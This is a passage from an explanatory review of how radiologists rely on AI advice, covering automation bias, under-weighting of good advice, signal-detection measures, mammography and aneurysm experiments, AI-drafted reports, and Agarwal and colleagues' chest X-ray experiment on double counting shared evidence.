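self-anchoring bias = log of [N010 / (N − N010)] ÷ [N011 / (N − N011)]

Automation bias is negative when clinicians reject wrong advice more often than they follow it. Self-anchoring bias is positive when they keep their own wrong answers more often than they accept a correction. The pooled values were −1.5 and 0.7 in the paper's table, but −1.83 and 0.56 in its text. Either pair suggests that under-reliance was the larger problem in these studies. Clinicians also kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. But Cabitza and colleagues go too far in calling automation bias negligible, because the radiologist in the worked example would also have a negative score, of about −0.2, despite following nine of 20 wrong suggestions.

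### Separating discrimination from readiness to follow

A radiologist can achieve a high relative AI reliance by recognising good advice or simply by following most advice. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, can separate the two. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. For yes-or-no questions, the hit rate is the same as relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The discrimination index, usually written d′, is:

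d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. In the worked example, the hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.45, so d′ = 0.52 − (−0.13) = 0.65. A d′ of 0 means that the radiologist accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The average of the two z values, here 0.20, measures the radiologist's general readiness to follow advice, and is positive if they tend to switch and negative if they tend to hold.

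For a radiologist who always switches, both rates are 1, so z is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, which makes both rates 20.5/21 and the discrimination index 0. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to a different task. The table uses the correction only for this radiologist, and also includes a more cautious radiologist.

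| | Reader in the example | Cautious reader | Reader who always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 20 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct holds, out of 20 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Switching rate | 58% | 30% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Discrimination index | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
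| Readiness to follow | 0.20 | −0.55 | 1.98 |

The first two readers score very differently on relative AI reliance and self-reliance, but they tell good advice from bad about equally well. The cautious reader mainly needs a reason to follow the AI more often. Both results are imprecise. With only 20 cases of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the first reader's index runs from roughly −0.15 to 1.45, so that reader may have no ability to discriminate. A hospital would need many more disagreements to assess an individual radiologist this way.

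When most AI advice is right, people can raise their overall appropriate reliance score just by following more of it. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

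Discrimination indices and net gains also treat all errors as equally serious, although missing a cancer is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) scores decisions by their payoffs, which can reflect such differences. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker and divides their shortfall into a reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and a discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. In one experiment the paper reanalyses, people who saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heatmaps, but a similar reliance loss.

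### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

The evidence suggests that trust scores predict behaviour only moderately well, so hospitals probably cannot use a short questionnaire instead of these experiments. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.43, which means stated reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation does not show whether participants followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

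McGrath and colleagues report a much stronger result. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an AI system. But participants stated their intentions straight after rating their trust, and the system was imaginary. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act as they intend. A better test, which Jian and colleagues proposed in 1998, is to let a system's performance deteriorate and see whether trust scores and actual use fall together.

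In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the review provides little direct evidence about professionals. Strong and colleagues conclude that studies of clinicians have measured trust in too many different ways to establish how much stated trust differs from observed reliance, or in which direction.

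### Rare errors, uncertain diagnoses and clinical work

Over-reliance can be seen only when the AI is wrong, so it is hard to measure with an accurate system. Software that is 95% accurate makes about 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and relative self-reliance uses only the errors on scans that the radiologist first got right. Researchers can get more errors by simulating a less accurate system. Most of the studies by Cabitza and colleagues used AI that was right about 80% of the time. Even so, the spinal X-ray study had only 12 images and an AI accuracy of 78%, which implies wrong advice on about three images. Seven specialists read each image, but the results may still depend heavily on which images those were. Frequent errors can also make participants more suspicious than they would be of a more accurate system in their normal work.

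All the scores that separate good advice from bad require a correct reference diagnosis, but disagreements often involve scans whose diagnosis is uncertain. In the worked example, the radiologist appeared to reject correct advice in six of the 40 cases. If the reference diagnosis was wrong in two of those six and the radiologist was right to reject the advice, relative AI reliance would be 14/18, or 0.78, and relative self-reliance would be 13/22, or 0.59. Correcting those two labels would raise the discrimination index from 0.65 to about 1.0.

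Clinical work rarely provides the necessary records, because radiologists who use AI as an aid during reading never record an independent first answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice, and only four showed the advice from the start. Asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour, since people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. A hospital's routine records can still show how often radiologists accept or override the AI, as in Kottler's check for suspiciously high acceptance. To find out whether they do so in the right cases, the hospital could hide the AI's output on a sample of scans until the radiologist has recorded an answer, then follow up the patients.

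## Following wrong AI advice

Automation bias can lead a radiologist into two mistakes. If the software marks a normal structure as disease, the radiologist may accept the false alarm and send a healthy patient for more tests. If it fails to mark a real lesion, the radiologist may take the lack of a mark as reassurance and overlook the lesion too. A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking closely at the marked spot, but to find a lesion the software missed, the radiologist needs to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no software.

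### How a suggestion changes a reading

An AI mark on an image draws the radiologist's eyes and narrows the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With AI support, the radiologists looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a narrower search can be worthwhile. But they may miss lesions outside the marked areas, because radiologists can miss even very large objects when their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which about 83% of 24 radiologists looking for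 lung nodules on CT failed to notice an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

The AI's suggestion also changes how much visible evidence the radiologist needs before calling something a lesion. A faint shadow that would look harmless if the software passed over it may look suspicious once the software has flagged it. This shift is a bias only when it is larger than the flag's likelihood ratio warrants.

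Finally, the radiologist may discount evidence that contradicts the software. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed their assessment of the breast, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had highlighted something they overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, which suggests some became more confident without seeing anything new.

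People may respond similarly to any apparent expert. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to an AI system as when they attributed it to a human.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Breast radiologists had already used an older kind of software, computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. It gained approval and insurance coverage in the United States and spread widely. Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the benefit everyone had assumed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had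 found unaided, and a population-scale comparison in which accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Pesapane blames both how radiologists read mammograms with the software and how the profession evaluated and deployed it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond when the advice is a complete assessment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

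| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, correctly assessed only five or six of the 12 mammograms on which the AI gave wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists got two or three right. They were also the most influenced by suggestions that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

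The radiologists gave a different category about one time in five even when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying it. If the percentages in the table apply to the 40 later mammograms, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly, compared with the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with correct AI advice and mammograms with wrong advice, but had no unaided readings of the same cases, which makes the harm from wrong advice hard to isolate. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore includes any benefit from correct advice. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms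 would change these figures.

A radiologist can also choose the wrong category and still make the right decision. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that nothing suspicious is present, so confusing them would rarely affect the patient, but raising a 2 to a 4 could lead to a biopsy. Both errors count equally in the percentages of correct ratings.

Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be in a clinic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a Google system tested on 115,973 British mammograms had a specificity of 94.3%, so it falsely flagged about 6% of women without cancer. But its sensitivity was only 54.1%, because the researchers counted cancers found over 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. Software can therefore be right about nearly every woman and still falsely reassure many who have cancer.

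The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience. It can't show how often this happens in clinics, where a wrong rating has consequences and radiologists may have used a tool for months rather than for ten mammograms. It also doesn't show that AI does more harm than good. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Any automation bias in the trial did not cancel out the benefit.

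### Overlooking what the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast-screening service read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six.

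Eye tracking offers a partial explanation. In these cases, the readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues' view that the readers put less effort into searching. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to account for losing nearly half the cancers. The readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

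When the software marked something on a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers were still less likely to recall her than when they read without it. Their specificity on these false alarms rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which the software scored three areas of a normal mammogram at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the software, perhaps because the low scores reassured the others.

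Alternatively, the readers may have become generally less willing to recall women in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. Every unaided reading came first, so the order could have contributed. The readers also had little experience using AI, and might learn with practice to search unmarked images more carefully.

The same problem matters when AI replaces one of two human readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI read first and a radiologist read second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. The count doesn't show whether the radiologists missed those 32 because of automation bias or because the cancers were hard for anyone to see, but in either case the second reading did not catch the AI's errors.

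### Accepting false alarms

False alarms had a clearer effect in a study of brain aneurysms, which are arterial bulges that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans twice, with and without commercial software. On ten of the scans, the software marked a normal feature, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm.

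Without the software, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of these features. With it, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 certain ratings to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the three very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, individual differences could explain part of the pattern.

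The software helped the inexperienced readers too. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Some additional follow-up scans may be acceptable if readers find more aneurysms. But many of the readers assumed the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. Kim and colleagues chose the scans to test reactions to false alarms, so the study provides little evidence to support that confidence.

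Accuracy can fall even when no errors have been planted in the AI's advice. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a 2026 study in Munich in which five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false positives increased. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident with AI.

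### Errors in AI-drafted reports

When AI drafts the report, the radiologist has to check text as well as images. The radiologist can compare a false finding with the scan, but an omitted finding leaves no sentence to check. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found about six critical errors per 100 AI-generated reports and three per 100 original reports. The radiologists who assessed the reports often disagreed about how serious the errors were.

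In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CTs, starting from either a standard template for a normal scan or a draft written by GPT-4, a large language model. The researchers deliberately put one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, into half the drafts. With drafts, median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the average number of clinically significant errors per finished report fell from 0.38 to 0.27.

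The difference in errors was not statistically significant. Those averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, so the study could easily have failed to detect a harmful effect. The researchers counted all significant errors in the finished reports, so their count doesn't show how many of the inserted errors the readers had left in. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which made false findings easier to notice but didn't help with omissions. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

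Studies of drafts in more realistic conditions have mostly been favourable. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that AI drafts of X-ray reports improved documentation efficiency by 15.5% in live clinical use at Northwestern University, with no loss of accuracy. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that radiologists made fewer major errors with Aidoc's drafting software in an evaluation on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Even when total errors fall, the remaining errors can include new ones that radiologists copied from the drafts.

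In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists used a language model to help with the impression, the part of a brain MRI report that gives the likely diagnosis. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, correcting 104 but replacing 24 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, for a net gain of 80 correct diagnoses.

Radiologists may also check drafts less as they get used to them. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, an article in Radiology Business, describes a study of 756 chest X-rays in which five radiologists approved a growing share of drafts unchanged over time. This could reflect better-calibrated trust or growing complacency, depending on how many errors were in the drafts they approved.

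### What makes wrong advice more persuasive

Experience gives radiologists some protection, at least against false suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found this, as did a study of 10 readers and 100 chest cases described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In that study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a language model's wrong diagnosis, while a more persuasive rationale raised them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 among all participants.

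Yet the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study overlooked many cancers the software had missed. Experience may help radiologists recognise that a marked artery is normal, but it can't help with a lesion they never look at.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

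In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays unaided and then with supposed AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Bernstein told The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), that radiologists are probably easier to mislead on ambiguous cases, but that wrong results also misled them on less ambiguous ones. The effort of checking may matter separately from ambiguity. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias increased when verification was more complex. For example, a lesion may be obvious on one CT slice but take a long time to find among several hundred.

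That would also make time pressure a likely cause of over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial in which Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to worsen automation bias, though the experiment they were discussing did not test this. Fast reading isn't proof of over-reliance, since Kim and colleagues' readers took 24% less time with AI and their overall specificity stayed at 79%. A direct test would have radiologists read comparable scans with the same AI advice, with and without a deadline.

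The effect of the AI's error rate is also uncertain. The advice was wrong in 13% of cases in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' and 47% of cases in Taib and colleagues', but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. If the frequent errors in experiments put readers on their guard, readers in a clinic might be more likely to follow wrong advice. Low disease prevalence could add to the problem. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss a larger share of cases as prevalence falls, and most experiments include far more disease than a screening programme does.

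The error rate also determines whether the benefits of right advice outweigh the harm from wrong advice. Suppose radiologists read the mammograms of 1,000 women with cancer, using software that marks 800 of the cancers and misses 200. If the software raises detection of the marked cancers by 10 percentage points and lowers detection of the others by the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found, the radiologists find 80 more of the marked cancers and 64 fewer of the others. If the software misses 300, they find 70 more of the marked cancers and 96 fewer of the others. On these assumptions, the software does more harm than good if it misses more than about 24% of cancers.

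## Discounting good AI advice and counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by giving good AI advice too little weight. This is harder to detect than following wrong advice, because a radiologist who moves only partway towards an AI system's output may be right to stop there. Agarwal and colleagues compared how far the 227 radiologists in their chest X-ray experiment moved with how far they should have moved. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, but treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image.

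### How the experiment worked

The experiment used the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of several findings from the image alone. Radiologists used a slider to report how likely they thought each finding was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

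Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, saw 50 randomly chosen examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so a low opinion of it is unlikely to explain why they gave it so little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | How AI assistance varied |
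|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each patient appeared once, in one of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each patient appeared in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Each patient appeared first without AI, then with it |

Design 1 rules out memory of an earlier reading, but it can't show how AI changes one radiologist's view of one scan. Design 2 can, if radiologists forget what they saw two weeks before. They apparently did, since AI output from an earlier session had no visible effect on later readings. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but a second look at a scan might change a radiologist's mind even without AI.

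Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

### More agreement with the AI, but no more accuracy

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so they had plenty to gain from its advice. Seeing the AI's output brought the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to its own.

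But their probabilities came no closer to the panel's answers. With the X-ray alone, they were 22.6 points away on average, on a 100-point scale. AI assistance increased the distance by 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

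The average is flat because gains and losses offset each other. AI assistance helped when the AI's score strongly indicated that a finding was absent, and did harm when the score was in the uncertain middle range. It also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the readings of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this second pattern could be chance, because an unaided reading that was unusually good by luck tends to look worse when repeated. The split by AI score is stronger evidence because it doesn't group cases by the radiologists' readings.

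Someone who used Bayes' theorem correctly could expect to do at least as well with the AI's output as without it, because uninformative output would leave their estimate unchanged. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly.

### Two mistakes in one equation

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the evidence with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

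Without b and d, this is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, with logarithms turning multiplication into addition. The weight b shows how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI, and d shows how much of their own reading they keep. A radiologist who follows the theorem has b = 1 and d = 1.

Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. If b is larger than d, the radiologist shows automation bias.

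Radiologists who show signal dependence neglect, the double counting described earlier, use the overall likelihood ratio when they should use the conditional ratio, which allows for the overlap between the AI's advice and their own reading.

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist read the same scan with and without AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from the unaided reading and the AI's score together, which gave them the conditional ratio. They then fitted three versions of the equation:

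| Likelihood ratio in the equation | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Conditional on the radiologist's reading of that finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Conditional on readings and AI scores for other findings too | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

In every version, the weight on the AI is well below the weight on the radiologist's own reading, so the evidence for automation neglect doesn't depend on which version is right. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is that the version with the overall ratio fits far better than the others.

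In the earlier head CT example, a flag with an overall ratio of 18 should have raised the radiologist's probability of bleeding from 20% to 50%, but double counting at full weight raised it to 82%. With the estimated weights, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the final odds are 18^0.26 × (1/4)^0.88 = 0.63, or a probability of about 38%. Here the discount more than cancels the double counting, so the radiologist under-relies on the flag.

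### Why double counting can make good advice harmful

If automation neglect were the only mistake, AI assistance could not make a radiologist's decisions worse on average. A radiologist who uses the correct ratio and gives full weight to their own reading always moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If that partial move takes them across the threshold for recommending follow-up, the full move would have done so too. They therefore never switch to a decision that the evidence doesn't support, although they miss some of the AI's benefit. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any threshold.

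Double counting removes this protection because the overall and conditional ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose that a finding is present in 15% of patients, and that a radiologist puts its probability at 30% on a particular scan. The AI's score is also 30%, twice the usual rate, so it looks like evidence for the finding, with an overall ratio of about 2.4. But diseased scans that look this suspicious to the radiologist might usually get a higher score, which would make 30% mild evidence against the finding, with a conditional ratio of 0.8. The correct probability is then about 26%. A radiologist who uses the overall ratio instead raises the estimate to 35%, even with b at only 0.26 and d at 1.

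That mistake could change the patient's care. The median radiologist in the experiment made recommendations as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of about 33% for recommending follow-up. In the example, the radiologist would correctly have recommended no follow-up without the AI, but recommends it when using the AI.

The experiment contains many cases like this. When the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted all the unaided readings by how someone who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI:

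| Response to the AI if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed effect of AI on distance from the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The gains and losses almost cancel, which explains how radiologists could respond to an accurate AI without becoming more accurate. The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions, because the sorting depends partly on the same unaided readings used as the baseline.

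The weight on the radiologist's own reading, d, may also cause a smaller harm. The proof that under-weighting the AI's advice is harmless requires d to be exactly 1. With d = 0.88, a radiologist's estimate moves from 10% to about 13% even if the AI adds no information. Agarwal and colleagues regard 0.88 as close enough to 1, and the change is small, but it could matter for a patient just below the threshold.

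Discounting the AI can also protect a radiologist who double-counts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who completely ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. In the model, a more capable AI can make this person less accurate if they already have more than 1 − (weight on the AI)/2 of its evidence. That threshold is 50% at full weight and 87% at a weight of 0.26. Encouraging radiologists to trust AI more could therefore backfire if they keep counting the shared evidence twice.

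People outside radiology under-weight AI advice too. Kong and colleagues also analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and estimated that these people gave the chatbot's advice 0.285 of the correct weight. The chatbots still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. According to a simulation, giving the advice the correct weight would have added another 2.6 points with the stronger of two chatbots and almost nothing with the weaker one.

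### How far the results reach

Agarwal and colleagues first issued their paper in 2023, and the August 2026 version is still based on an AI model from 2019. Radiologists might give a newer model more weight, and its errors might overlap with theirs more or less than the older model's did. The finding that assistance didn't improve accuracy is therefore weak evidence about current software. How people combine a probability with their own judgement is less likely to have changed.

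The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the panel of five specialists, because many chest findings have no definitive test. The AI's ranking depends heavily on the standard used. It beat 78% of the radiologists when judged against the panel, 61% when judged only on cases where the panel's answer was clear, and 43% when judged against the other participants' readings with clinical history. Participants may share habits that make them agree with one another, so the last figure could understate the AI's relative accuracy. The conclusion about assistance depends less on the standard. Across the alternatives, the average effect of AI assistance ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9.

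The evidence for automation neglect also depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. A radiologist may say 30% for scans on which the panel found disease much less often than that. When Agarwal and colleagues converted the unaided probabilities into the frequencies the panel found, the best-fitting version of the equation had b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. With that correction, the radiologists appear to discount both sources by about the same amount. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, so signal dependence neglect is the more secure finding.

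### Who benefits from AI assistance

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI, so hospitals would benefit from knowing in advance which ones will. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors of who improves among 140 radiologists from the same experiment, using 15 chest findings. AI's effect on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would improve.

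Radiologists' unaided accuracy also did not predict how much they benefited from AI, which is surprising because weaker readers have more to gain from a good adviser. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong association between low accuracy and benefit from AI, but it was largely an artefact. A radiologist who does badly on a scan by bad luck will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI, and the improvement will look like a benefit of assistance.

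Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, the match between a radiologist's confidence and their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated in this sense. This trait concerns self-knowledge, not trust in the AI. Martin counted each assessment as right or wrong and found that accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it.

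When Martin considered unaided accuracy and confidence calibration together, both predicted how much a radiologist improved with AI. Among radiologists with equally well-calibrated confidence, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. These differences are about as large as the average benefit of AI.

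Neither accuracy nor well-calibrated confidence was by itself a significant predictor of how much radiologists benefited from AI. The most likely reason is that accurate radiologists also tended to have better-calibrated confidence. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits. Higher accuracy went with a smaller benefit and better calibration with a larger one, so the two would partly cancel.

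Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with Martin's because Yu and colleagues never tested accuracy and confidence together. But Martin's result is fragile. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample, both associations kept the same direction but could have been due to chance. The association with self-knowledge could also have been due to chance when Martin used a different measure of calibration. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance.

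The pattern does have support from outside radiology. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, which Martin co-authored, participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants with low ability gained most from AI if they knew their ability was low. A radiologist who knows which scans they find difficult might similarly know when to defer. The evidence is still too weak to determine who should use AI, and Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response in a realistic trial instead.

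### Why other experiments find over-reliance

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave AI too little weight, whereas those in the mammography experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues often made errors by following its wrong advice. The same radiologist can do both. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, a radiologist puts its probability at 20% on a healthy patient's scan, and the AI wrongly gives it 95%. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, the radiologist raises the estimate to 46%, which is high enough to recommend follow-up. An experiment that measured only the final decision would count this as over-reliance, even though the radiologist gave the AI about a quarter of the weight appropriate for independent evidence of that strength.

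Yu and colleagues found this kind of harm in the same data that show under-weighting. When the AI's score was within 20 points of the panel's probability, assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the score was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings were in that group, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate one. An experiment that deliberately includes many wrong suggestions will therefore show much more harm than one that uses a model's natural errors.

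Deceiving participants may add to the difference. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI before the planted errors began, so part of what looks like automation bias may be sensible trust in a misleading track record. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists a random sample of genuine AI output. Planted errors may also be more convincing than real ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, including advice labelled as coming from AI.

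The format of the advice matters too. A radiologist can move part of the way towards a probability, but can only accept or reject a BI-RADS category. A category also doesn't show whether the AI was nearly certain or almost undecided. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists' data with an economics experiment in which the AI gave qualitative recommendations, and reports that advice shifted people's beliefs in its direction in both, so a numerical format doesn't stop people from responding. In the radiologists' data, confident AI scores had the largest effect when they contradicted a strong initial opinion, as wrong suggestions often do on scans that a radiologist would have read correctly.

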